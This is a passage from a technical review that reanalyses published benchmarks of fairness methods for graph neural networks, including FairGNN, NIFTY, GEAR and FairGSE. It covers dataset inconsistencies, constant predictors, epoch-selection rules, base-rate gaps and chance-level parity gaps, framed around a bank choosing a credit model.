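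Pokec has the same problem. Dong and colleagues list 882,765 edges for Pokec-z, probably because they count a friendship twice when both users have declared it. Sasaki uses the name Pokec-z for a graph of 7,659 users and calls the full graph Pokec-z-Large. A plain GCN reached 68.6% accuracy on the small graph and 90.1% on the large one. Much of that difference must come from the labels, since about half the labelled users in the small graph have a positive label, compared with 29% in the large one.

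Anyone reproducing a published result should remove self-links and duplicate edges after loading the graph, then compare the edge count and the share of positive labels with those in the paper.

### Whether the edges help at all

A method for making GNNs fair is only worth testing on a graph where a GNN has something to offer. Qian and colleagues checked this by adding an MLP, which ignores the edges, to the comparison. They tuned every model over a grid of settings, chose the epoch to report by the same rule for all of them, and averaged five runs. Accuracy is in percent and Δ_SP in percentage points:

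| Graph | Measure | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Accuracy | 88.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 77.7 |
| | Δ_SP | 0.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Credit | Accuracy | 76.9 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| | Δ_SP | 2.3 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| German | Accuracy | 71.4 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| | Δ_SP | 7.3 | 36.7 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 65.2 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| | Δ_SP | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
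| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 67.4 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| | Δ_SP | 6.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 67.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 62.4 |
| | Δ_SP | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

On Bail, the MLP was more accurate than all three graph models and had the smallest Δ_SP. Qian and colleagues attribute this to how the edges were made. An edge between similar people repeats what their features already show, and averaging over such neighbours can blur the differences between defendants.

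Their counts of edge types support this explanation. On German, 59% of edges join two people with the same label, and 58% would if edges were placed without regard to labels, so a neighbour's label is almost no help in predicting a person's own. On Bail the shares are 78% and 53%, so neighbours do tend to share a label, but probably because they share the features that predict it, and the MLP also uses those features.

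On the graphs with real relationships, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, so Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that all six graphs lack useful edges. But the fairness methods lost most or all of that gain on the Pokec graphs. FairGNN's result on Pokec-z is close to the MLP's in both accuracy and Δ_SP. If the bank found the same thing on its own network, it could drop the graph and use an MLP.

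To get better tests, Qian and colleagues built seven new graphs, on which the edges were supposed to improve accuracy and also to increase bias. Two are fully synthetic, with 5,000 nodes each. The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw s and the label together for each node, with a chosen probability for each of the four combinations.
2. Draw one set of features whose average depends on the label, and another whose average depends on s.
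3. Join the two sets into one feature vector.
4. Draw each possible edge with a probability that depends on the s and label of both ends.

The fourth step controls the bias. In the first synthetic graph, each pair of negative nodes is joined with probability 0.008 in group 0 and 0.004 in group 1. The negative nodes in group 0 therefore have more neighbours of their own kind, and a GCN classified 95% of them correctly, compared with 79% of those in group 1. Group 1 therefore received more false positives, which widened Δ_SP.

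Qian and colleagues made three more graphs by editing German, Bail and Credit. On German, they deleted 4,000 edges between people in group 0 with different labels and added 2,500 edges between people with the same s and label. On Credit, they deleted 300,000 edges of the first type, judging by the edge counts, although the text gives 30,000. The share of edges joining people with the same label rose from 59% to 75% on German and from 74% to 94% on Credit.

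These edits use the true labels of all nodes, including those in the test set, so a GCN's accuracy on the edited Credit graph comes partly from label information that the researchers built into the edges. The edited graphs can still show whether a method removes a known bias, but not how much accuracy a real credit network would add.

The last two come from Twitter. Sport has 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as s and the league (NBA or MLB) as the label. Occupation has 6,951 users, with gender as s and computer science or psychology as the label. Edges show who follows whom, and the features summarise the text of people's tweets. Sasaki instead got real edges by extracting people and their relationships, such as parent and child, from three public knowledge bases: YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. The label is a person's occupation, and s is nationality in YAGO and DBpedia and gender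 in Wikidata.

### Models that give everyone the same label

A bank that approves every applicant has a Δ_SP and a Δ_EO of zero, and its decisions can also look accurate. On Credit, 77.9% of people have a positive label, so predicting a positive label for everyone gives 77.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 88%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of people with positive labels who are correctly identified. On German, predicting a positive label for everyone gives 70% accuracy and an F1 of 82%.

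None of the four models in Qian and colleagues' comparison beat that accuracy on Credit, and the best model on German beat it by only 1.5 points. FairGNN's results on German, 69.8% accuracy and an F1 of 82.1%, are almost exactly those of a model that labels everyone positive.

The MLP's apparent win on Credit is probably the same effect. Its mean accuracy was 76.91% (standard deviation 1.94), and its mean Δ_SP was 2.26 (standard deviation 4.51). If four of five runs give the same value and the fifth gives a different one, the standard deviation is twice the distance between the mean and the common value. That would make the common accuracy 76.91 + 0.97 = 77.88% and the common Δ_SP 2.26 − 2.26 = 0. F1 and Δ_EO fit this pattern too. So in four of the five runs the MLP almost certainly predicted a positive label for everyone. In the fifth, its accuracy would have been 73.0% and its Δ_SP 11.3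 points, which is what the GCN got. The result on Bail does not have this problem, because a constant prediction there is at most 62% accurate.

AUC does not show whether a model predicts the same class for everyone, because a model can rank people sensibly while giving them all scores above 0.5. The MLP's AUC on Credit was 71%, the highest of the four.

Ye and colleagues propose the false positive rate (FPR) as an extra measure. This is the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction, and it is 100% for a model that approves everyone. On Credit they compared a plain GCN with several fairness methods, including DAB-GNN, FairGP and Yang and colleagues' FairSIN, and with their own method, FairGSE:

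| Method | Accuracy (%) | Δ_SP (points) | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.7 | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 5.1 | 41.5 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 1.6 | 78.4 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 0.7 | 84.7 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 |

Among the fairness methods in the table, a smaller Δ_SP always goes with a higher FPR. FairSIN has the best Δ_SP and nearly the best accuracy, but it gives almost everyone the same label. Ye and colleagues say it classifies nearly all customers as defaulters. It more likely classifies nearly all of them as non-defaulters, since about 22% of the people in the original data defaulted and 78% have the positive label. If so, a bank using FairSIN would lend to almost everyone, including those who won't repay.

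FairGSE tries to avoid this by changing the edges. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, and trains the weights to raise the graph's two-dimensional structural entropy, which is high when the edge weight is spread evenly over the members of each group and when much of it lies on edges between groups. A second loss keeps each node's representation in the reweighted graph close to its representation in the original, so that the reweighting doesn't destroy useful structure. The method needs s for every node.

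Ye and colleagues also state a theorem that limits the FPR of any classifier trained on the resulting representations:

FPR ≤ r / (1 + r) + √(2 × (H_max − H))

Here r is the share of people with a negative label, H is the entropy of the graph and H_max is its highest possible value. The limit can't be right as stated. On Credit, r is 0.22, so the limit at the highest entropy would be 18%, but a classifier that approves everyone has an FPR of 100% on any graph. The proof assumes, without justification, that the average FPR of the two groups is at most r / (1 + r).

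The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. FairGSE cut Δ_SP by about two thirds without raising the FPR. Its FPR was 4.5 points lower than the GCN's, but the GCN's FPR varied by 11 points between runs, so this drop may be noise.

The same check changes how Sasaki's Wikidata results look. About 67% of the labelled people there are politicians. FairGNN had an accuracy of 66.5% and a Δ_SP of 0.2 points, and the plain GCN had 67.1% and 2.0 points, so neither did noticeably better than calling everyone a politician. FairSIN reached 73.0% accuracy, but its Δ_SP was 21.1 points. Ranking by Δ_SP would put FairSIN last, even though it was the only one of the three that clearly beat the majority-class accuracy.

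The bank should therefore check each model's share of positive predictions and FPR before looking at any fairness gap. It could also replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with positive labels and the accuracy among people with negative labels, so a constant predictor always scores 50%.

### Which epoch to report

Training produces a different model after every epoch, and someone has to decide which one to test. In ordinary classification the usual choice is the epoch with the best validation result. With fairness there are two goals, and Qian and colleagues found three rules in use:

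- **Thresholds:** drop the epochs whose validation accuracy or AUC is below a preset value, then take the one with the smallest fairness gaps. FairGNN's public code does this.
- **Lowest loss:** take the epoch with the lowest validation loss. NIFTY's code does this.
- **Highest AUC:** take the epoch with the highest validation AUC. NIFTY's developers did this when they ran FairGNN for comparison.

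The NIFTY paper compared the two methods under different rules. Qian and colleagues propose using a fourth rule for every method. The rule is to find the highest validation accuracy, AUC and F1 reached in any epoch, keep the epochs that reach at least a set percentage of each maximum, and choose the one with the smallest sum of Δ_SP and Δ_EO. The percentage starts at 95% and goes down to 90% in steps of one percentage point.

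The choice matters a great deal on the NBA graph. These are FairGNN's results there under each rule:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | F1 (%) | Δ_SP | Δ_EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 69.0 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Lowest loss | 69.0 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Highest AUC | 47.9 | 79.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposed rule | 70.9 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The highest-AUC rule selected a model that predicted a below-median salary for everyone. This model has the best AUC in the table and perfect fairness, but it is useless as a classifier. FairGNN's Δ_EO is 16 times as high under the lowest-loss rule as under the thresholds, at the same accuracy.

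On Credit, NIFTY's accuracy ranged from 60.4% with the highest-AUC rule to 74.7% with the proposed one, and its Δ_SP from 13.3 to 8.7 points. On Pokec-n, the rule made little difference, with FairGNN's Δ_SP staying between 8.1 and 9.0.

The German dataset is too noisy to show much. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on it under the three existing rules and report the results in two tables. In one, Δ_SP is 2.6 points with the thresholds, 8.2 with the lowest loss and 5.6 with the highest AUC. In the other, it is 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9. The lowest-loss rule is worst in the first table and best in the second, so the results vary about as much between runs as between rules.

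The proposed rule is an improvement, mainly because it treats all methods alike and needs no hand-picked thresholds. As printed, however, the algorithm works through all the percentages without stopping, and every epoch that passes at 95% also passes at 90%. It therefore selects the epoch with the smallest gap among those that pass at 90%, and the stricter levels only break ties. Qian and colleagues probably intended it to stop at the strictest level that any epoch passes.

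The more serious weakness is that the rule can favour constant predictors. On Credit, an epoch in which the model approves everyone has nearly the highest accuracy and F1 available, can have a good AUC, and has gaps of exactly zero, so no useful model can beat it. This is presumably why the MLP approved everyone in four of its five runs. Using balanced accuracy instead of accuracy would fix this, because a constant predictor scores 50%, which is at least 90% of the best value only if no epoch gets above 55.6%.

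Sasaki measured how much these choices matter across nine graphs, with eight methods, four types of GNN and three stopping rules. The rules were highest accuracy, highest F1, and a mixed score that adds accuracy and F1 and subtracts half the sum of the two gaps. Sasaki then divided the variation in the results between the three choices:

| Graphs | Measure | Method (%) | GNN type (%) | Stopping rule (%) |
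|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and Credit | Accuracy | 53.9 | 43.7 | 2.4 |
| | Δ_SP | 55.1 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
| Pokec, four versions | Accuracy | 78.0 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| | Δ_SP | 84.4 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Knowledge bases | Accuracy | 46.6 | 9.3 | 44.2 |
| | Δ_SP | 48.5 | 4.0 | 47.4 |

On Bail and Credit, the stopping rule had almost no effect on accuracy but accounted for over a third of the variation in Δ_SP. On the knowledge bases, the stopping rule mattered about as much as the method. Two papers can therefore report similar accuracy but have Δ_SP figures that aren't comparable because they used different stopping rules.

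The same question comes up when choosing settings such as FairGNN's α and β. Dong and colleagues pick the settings with the lowest validation loss. Larger weights on the fairness terms usually raise the loss, so this tends to favour small weights and may understate how much a method can improve fairness. The bank should decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up, then tune every method, including the plain GCN and the MLP, under that limit.

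### The gap a perfect classifier would have

Even a perfect classifier has a Δ_SP equal to the base-rate gap, the difference between the groups' true rates of positive labels, as in the earlier example of eight loan applicants. Qian and colleagues publish the number of people in each combination of s and label, which is enough to calculate the gap. On Bail, 3,860 of 9,317 people in one group have a positive label (41.4%), and 3,244 of 9,559 in the other (33.9%), a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

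Even a perfect classifier loses accuracy when the gap in positive prediction rates between two groups with different base rates is closed completely. The smallest possible loss comes from changing predictions only in the smaller group until its rate matches the larger group's. This loss equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of people.

| Graph | Positive labels, group 0 (%) | Positive labels, group 1 (%) | Base-rate gap (points) | Least accuracy lost at Δ_SP = 0 (points) |
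|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 72.3 | 64.8 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Bail | 41.4 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Credit | 78.4 | 72.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Occupation | 49.2 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 16.6 |
| Sport | 92.3 | 6.8 | 85.5 | 42.5 |

In the Sport dataset, race and league are almost the same variable. No model with a Δ_SP of zero can be more than 57.5% accurate there, so we shouldn't expect a fairness method to reach parity and stay useful.

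Most classifiers make errors, and these change the expected gap. If the errors are equally common in both groups, then

Δ_SP = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the share of people with positive labels whom the model finds. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the expected Δ_SP on Sport is 77 points. A GCN that was 95% accurate had one of 81, so nearly all of its gap came from the labels and very little from unequal treatment.

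On Bail, the GCN's Δ_SP of 7.4 points and FairGNN's 7.3 are about what a perfect classifier would have. The MLP's 0.8 is far below the base-rate gap between the groups, which is possible only if its errors offset that gap. Its Δ_EO of 4.4 points is no better than the GCN's 4.3. The MLP's higher accuracy is an advantage, but its small Δ_SP is not evidence that it treats the two groups more alike.

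A small Δ_SP may still be the right goal, for example if the labels record past discrimination. But the bank should report the base-rate gap next to every Δ_SP, so readers can tell whether a method widened, reproduced or removed that gap.

### The gap that chance produces

Even a classifier that treats both groups identically will show some gap on a finite test set. If a share q of people get a positive prediction, and the test set has n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups, the standard error of the difference is

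√(q(1 − q)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

When the gap is due to chance alone, its average size, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times the standard error. Ma and colleagues' synthetic graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 400 are for testing, and 40% of nodes have s = 1. That gives 240 test nodes with s = 0 and 160 with s = 1. With q at one half, the standard error is 0.051 and the average gap from chance alone is 0.041, the four points mentioned earlier.

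Ma and colleagues ran eight methods on this graph, and seven had a Δ_SP between 4.2 and 8.1 points. Only NIFTY built on a GCN, at 19.9 points, is clearly different.

The same calculation for the other graphs, assuming that a quarter of the people are in the test set (half for NBA), gives:

| Graph | Test set, by group | Δ_SP from chance (points) | Δ_SP in Qian and colleagues' comparison (points) |
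|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | about 150 and 50 | 6.5 | 1.9 to 6.2 |
| German | 172 and 78 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 7.3, and 36.7 for the GCN |
| Credit | 6,829 and 671 | 1.3 | 2.3 to 11.5 |
| Bail | 2,329 and 2,390 | 1.1 | 0.8 to 7.4 |

On the NBA graph, the gaps of all four models are within the range of chance, so their order is uninformative. On German, the GCN's large gap is real, but the differences between the other three models are not established. Δ_EO is noisier because it uses only people with positive labels. On NBA, that leaves about 25 players in the smaller group, so chance alone would give a Δ_EO of around 8 points.

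Repeating the experiment does not remove this effect, since most papers take the absolute value of each run's gap before averaging. Gaps of +5 and −5 points then average to 5 instead of 0. The bank should keep the sign, average the gap over several test splits, and report how much it varies. If it has only one test set, it can shuffle the values of s among the test clients a thousand times and compute Δ_SP each time. A gap no larger than most of the shuffled ones is not evidence of unequal treatment.

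The number of clients needed can be calculated beforehand. If the smaller group makes up 10% of clients and half of all clients are approved, the test set needs about 18,000 clients whose sensitive attribute s is known to bring the approval gap expected from chance alone below one percentage point. The NBA and German graphs have only 403 and 1,000 people in total.

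## What the reported numbers show about accuracy and fairness

In their developers' own tests, FairGNN nearly closed the parity gap while losing almost no accuracy, and GEAR almost eliminated changes of decision under counterfactuals. Most later reruns of FairGNN found smaller fairness gains and larger accuracy losses. There is less new evidence on GEAR, because one comparison that includes it mostly repeats the original figures, and two benchmarks leave it out.

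### FairGNN in its developers' tests

Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users per Pokec graph and 100 labelled NBA players, tested on half of the people whose label and s they knew, and ran every model five times. Debias-e is an adversarial classifier that uses DeepWalk embeddings instead of message passing. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Graph | Measure | GCN | FairGCN | GAT | FairGAT | Debias-e |
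|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 67.5 |
| | Δ_SP | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| | Δ_EO | 9.1 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 70.5 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| | Δ_SP | 9.6 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| | Δ_EO | 12.8 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 65.6 |
| | Δ_SP | 7.9 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
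| | Δ_EO | 17.8 | 1.2 | 15.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

On Pokec-z, FairGCN cut Δ_SP from 9.9 points to 0.9 and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. Neither version of FairGNN lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy on any of the three graphs. Debias-e was less accurate and less fair than FairGNN on all three, but it had no estimator, so its adversary could learn only from the few people whose s was known.

The gaps reported on NBA are suspiciously small. Chance alone would produce a Δ_SP of about 6.5 points on so few test players, yet FairGCN and FairGAT averaged 1.0 and 0.7. A choice such as which epoch or settings to report may have lowered the gaps for these particular players. This is less of a concern for the Pokec graphs, which have far more users.

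### GEAR in its developers' tests

Ma and colleagues averaged ten runs on random splits, with 60% of the nodes for training and 20% for testing. GraphSAGE is the fairest baseline for GEAR, since it was also the best encoder inside GEAR. The NIFTY results below are for the version built on GraphSAGE. Accuracy and δ_CF are in percent, and Δ_SP is in points:

| Graph | Measure | GCN | GraphSAGE | FairGNN | NIFTY | GEAR |
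|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 68.6 | 71.2 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 71.8 |
| | Δ_SP | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| | δ_CF | 10.1 | 17.2 | 67.8 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| Bail | Accuracy | 83.8 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| | Δ_SP | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| | δ_CF | 13.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Credit | Accuracy | 69.8 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| | Δ_SP | 10.8 | 10.9 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
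| | δ_CF | 4.2 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

GEAR's accuracy was within two points of GraphSAGE's on every dataset, and its δ_CF was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Its effect on parity was much less consistent. Δ_SP fell by about a third on Bail but only from 10.9 to 10.4 points on Credit, much less than the variation between runs. NIFTY did about as well as GEAR on Credit by every measure in the table, so GEAR's clearest advantage over NIFTY is on the synthetic graph.

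GEAR's two fairness scores on Credit are hard to reconcile. Changing people's s altered only 0.1% of its predictions, yet its Δ_SP was 10.4 points. GEAR assumes that nothing causes s. If that assumption and the test's counterfactuals were correct, a classifier that doesn't respond to s would have a Δ_SP near zero, with chance adding less than two points on a test set of 6,000 people. So either the assumption or the counterfactuals must be wrong on Credit. The counterfactuals may well be wrong, because they only shift each feature by the difference between the group means, and younger and older clients may also differ in other ways, such as how widely their payments vary. On the synthetic graph, where the counterfactuals are exact, GEAR's Δ_SP of 6.4 is much closer to the four points that chance alone would produce.

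On Credit, FairGNN was less accurate and less fair than a plain GCN, with a Δ_SP of 18.7 points against 10.8 and a Δ_EO of 17.5 against 8.7. Poor tuning could explain this, since Ma and colleagues list their settings for GEAR but not the loss weights they gave FairGNN. A weak age estimator could also explain it, because the edges in their version of Credit carry little information about age. FairGNN lowered δ_CF on Bail from 13.2% to 4.2%, but more than doubled it on Credit and raised it almost sevenfold on the synthetic graph.

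Ma and colleagues also write that GEAR beat every other fairness method on R², which measures how well the average s around a person predicts the decision. But on Bail, NIFTY built on a GCN did better, with an R² of 0.025 against GEAR's 0.038, though it was ten points less accurate. The ablation results list GEAR's R² on Bail as 0.049, apparently for the same model.

### FairGNN and GEAR side by side in the CAF paper

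Guo and colleagues compared their method CAF, which searches for real counterfactuals, with both FairGNN and GEAR on German, Bail and Credit. Their figures for GCN, GraphSAGE, FairGNN and GEAR on Bail and Credit match Ma and colleagues' to the last digit, including the standard deviations, so Guo and colleagues appear to have copied these results instead of rerunning the models.

Copying GEAR's results is harmless on Bail, where both papers use the same graph. But the Credit graph that Guo and colleagues describe has about ten times as many edges as the one Ma and colleagues used, so the CAF paper compares CAF on one graph with GEAR on another. CAF's lower Δ_SP on Credit, 8.6 points against GEAR's 10.4, could come from the graph, the method or both.

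Only the German results for FairGNN and GEAR are new. In the table, every method from FairGNN down uses GraphSAGE inside:

| Method | AUC (%) | F1 (%) | Δ_SP (points) | Δ_EO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.0 | 80.1 | 41.9 | 31.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.5 | 81.2 | 23.8 | 15.1 |
| FairGNN | 65.9 | 82.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| NIFTY | 72.1 | 79.2 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| GEAR | 65.8 | 78.0 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| CAF | 71.9 | 82.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

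GEAR cut GraphSAGE's Δ_SP by almost two thirds here, unlike on Credit, but lost nearly nine points of AUC. FairGNN lost as much AUC, and its F1 is almost what a model would get by labelling everyone a good risk. The two methods' Δ_SP values differ by about one point, while FairGNN's had a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so the comparison doesn't show which method is fairer.

Guo and colleagues also rank eight methods by their average place across all 12 results. CAF comes first, GEAR third and FairGNN last, behind the plain GCN. Two thirds of the results for FairGNN and GEAR come from the earlier paper, so this ranking largely repeats Ma and colleagues' finding and doesn't confirm it.

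### FairGNN on graphs built to test it

When Qian and colleagues reran FairGNN on the six usual graphs, it was over three points less accurate than a GCN on Pokec-z. They also ran the same models on their seven new graphs, of which New German, New Bail and New Credit are the edited ones. The figures are averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and Δ_SP in points:

| Graph | MLP accuracy | MLP Δ_SP | GCN accuracy | GCN Δ_SP | FairGNN accuracy | FairGNN Δ_SP | NIFTY accuracy | NIFTY Δ_SP |
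|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8 | 1.8 | 87.0 | 11.0 | 85.1 | 1.8 | 80.2 | 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0 | 10.5 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 74.7 | 1.2 | 73.1 | 31.9 |
| New German | 71.4 | 7.3 | 82.1 | 24.5 | 77.5 | 18.9 | 74.4 | 4.3 |
| New Bail | 88.1 | 0.8 | 92.2 | 10.0 | 91.6 | 9.3 | 80.5 | 5.4 |
| New Credit | 76.9 | 2.3 | 82.6 | 16.9 | 79.0 | 6.8 | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| Sport | 66.9 | 30.4 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 89.0 | 70.2 |
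| Occupation | 78.6 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 78.1 | 20.9 |

FairGNN removed nearly the whole gap on the two synthetic graphs and stayed more accurate than the MLP. These graphs suit its design because a classifier can ignore the half of each node's features that depends on s and lose little accuracy. The groups' features also differ only in their averages, a difference that a linear adversary and a covariance penalty can detect.

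The two synthetic graphs also show how parity reduces accuracy when the groups' true rates of positive labels differ. On Syn-1, where 51% of each group has a positive label, FairGNN lost 1.9 points of accuracy. On Syn-2, where the rates are 56% and 45%, it lost 4.2 points. Even a perfect classifier would have to lose 5.8 points to reach parity on Syn-2, so FairGNN's loss there does not mean the method is bad.

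FairGNN barely changed the GCN's results on New Bail and Sport. It had little room to do so on Sport, where Qian and colleagues' selection rule keeps only epochs with an accuracy of about 86% or more. Race nearly determines the league in that dataset, so no model that accurate can have a Δ_SP below about 57 points. On New Bail, the remaining gap of 9.3 points is not far above the base-rate gap of 7.5.

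On all 13 graphs, old and new, FairGNN had a lower Δ_SP than the GCN, though the difference was at most 0.2 points on Bail and NBA. Its accuracy was an average of 2.1 points lower than the GCN's, but in Dai and Wang's tests the drop never exceeded 0.4 points.

### A benchmark of ten methods

Dong and colleagues compared ten fairness methods on seven graphs. Seven methods target group measures such as Δ_SP. The other three target individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions. Besides five of the usual graphs, they built two co-authorship networks, AMiner-S and AMiner-L, with 39,424 and 129,726 researchers. There, s is the continent of a researcher's institution and the label is their main field. They chose each method's settings by the lowest validation loss and averaged three runs:

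| Graph | GCN AUC (%) | FairGNN AUC (%) | NIFTY AUC (%) | GCN Δ_SP (points) | FairGNN Δ_SP (points) | NIFTY Δ_SP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.2 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.1 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| German | 67.4 | 52.9 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 14.2 | 0.3 |
| Credit | 62.6 | 56.7 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Bail | 84.6 | 92.9 | 85.6 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
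| AMiner-S | 82.0 | 86.2 | 79.3 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| AMiner-L | 86.8 | Out of memory | 86.6 | 6.8 | Out of memory | 5.9 |

FairGNN had the best AUC of the group-fairness methods on Bail and AMiner-S, but on German its AUC was only slightly better than chance. On AMiner-L it ran out of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. AMiner-L has fewer edges than Pokec-z, which FairGNN handled, but each researcher has 5,694 features. The feature table alone takes about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A bank with a large network and many features per client should test FairGNN's memory use before adopting it.

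FairGNN had a higher AUC on four of the six graphs. At least on Pokec-z, this is more likely due to a weak baseline than to fairness training improving prediction. The plain GCN's AUC there was 64.2%, compared with 77.2% in Dai and Wang's tests and 74.9% in Qian and colleagues'.

Some of the benchmark's figures cannot be ordinary averages. FairGNN's Δ_SP on Credit is 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.6. But Δ_SP is never negative, so its standard deviation over three runs can be at most 1.73 times its mean, or 4.3 points here. Dong and colleagues may have averaged the signed gaps and then taken the absolute value, so that gaps favouring different groups in different runs offset each other. That is a defensible way to remove the effect of chance, but it gives smaller numbers than the method other papers use. FairGNN's accuracy on Credit, 79.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1, is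 even stranger, because at least one run would need an accuracy of 88% or more, while no other method averaged above 79%.

Dong and colleagues recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk to practitioners who care mainly about Δ_SP and Δ_EO. These methods learn embeddings from random walks adjusted to visit the two groups more evenly, and they don't use node features. On German and Credit, however, their AUCs were between 51% and 56%. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so a bank would gain little from their predictions even if they treated both groups equally. Dong and colleagues recommend FairGNN for balancing several group measures at once, including the difference in accuracy between groups.

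### What NIFTY's results say about GEAR

Neither benchmark includes GEAR. NIFTY is the only counterfactual method in either one, so its results are the best available guide to how counterfactual training affects parity. On Qian and colleagues' 13 graphs, NIFTY's parity gap (Δ_SP) was smaller than the GCN's on ten and larger on three. The largest increases were on the two synthetic graphs, where the gap grew from 11.0 to 15.8 points and from 22.0 to 31.9.

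NIFTY's failure on the synthetic graphs may not carry over to GEAR. NIFTY flips s but leaves the features that depend on it unchanged, so the classifier can still use them to separate the groups. GEAR's decoder should change those features too. Testing GEAR on these graphs would be especially useful, because they are where it is most likely to do better.

The accuracy figures are even less transferable. NIFTY's accuracy was on average 5.8 points below the GCN's across the 13 graphs, and 11.7 points below on New Bail. Part of that gap may come from NIFTY's weight normalisation, which GEAR does not use. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Bail, NIFTY lost 8.6 points when built on a GCN and 3.1 when built on GraphSAGE, while GEAR lost 0.2 compared with GraphSAGE. Both benchmarks used the GCN version of NIFTY.

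Neither benchmark measures δ_CF, so the results can show whether a counterfactual method also improves parity, but not whether it achieves counterfactual fairness.

### Why one method gets several scores

The same model names can stand for quite different experiments. These are the results for a plain GCN and FairGNN on Pokec, from four papers:

| Graph | Tests by | Features per user | Runs | GCN accuracy (%) | GCN Δ_SP | FairGNN accuracy (%) | FairGNN Δ_SP |
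|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dai and Wang | 59 | 5 | 70.2 | 9.9 | 70.0 | 0.9 |
| | Qian and colleagues | 69 | 5 | 69.4 | 4.8 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| | Dong and colleagues | 276 | 3 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 66.4 | 2.1 |
| Pokec-n | Dai and Wang | 59 | 5 | 70.5 | 9.6 | 70.1 | 0.8 |
| | Qian and colleagues | 69 | 5 | 70.2 | 7.8 | 65.7 | 5.8 |
| | Dong and colleagues | 265 | 3 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 66.8 | 8.1 |
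| | *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* | 266 | 5 | 68.6 | 3.8 | 67.4 | 3.3 |

FairGNN narrowed the gap in every row, but by anywhere from 12% to 92%. Results differ between papers even before a fairness method is added, with the plain GCN's Δ_SP on Pokec-n ranging from 3.8 to 14.7 points. So a bank can't compare a Δ_SP of 0.8 from one paper with 3.3 from another, but it can compare each with the GCN from the same paper if the researchers tuned that GCN as carefully as the fairness method.

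These differences come partly from the data. The papers report between 59 and 276 features per user for what they call the same graph. More features can help a model predict the label, but they can also give it more proxies for region.

The networks also differed in size. Dai and Wang's FairGCN had a hidden layer of 128 units, whereas Qian and colleagues used 32 for FairGNN and 16 for the GCN. The loss weights probably don't explain the difference in results, because Qian and colleagues' search included 100 and 1, the values FairGNN's public code uses on Pokec-z.

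The papers also use different rules for choosing epochs and settings.

FairGNN's results vary even within one paper. Qian and colleagues' main results for FairGNN on Pokec-z are 66.0% accuracy and a Δ_SP of 2.4 points. Their appendix, which compares epoch-selection rules, gives 68.2% and 0.8 points under the rule used for the main results. The difference in accuracy is about one standard deviation between runs (2.1 points). FairGNN appears to lower accuracy by more than three points in the first result and by about one point in the second.

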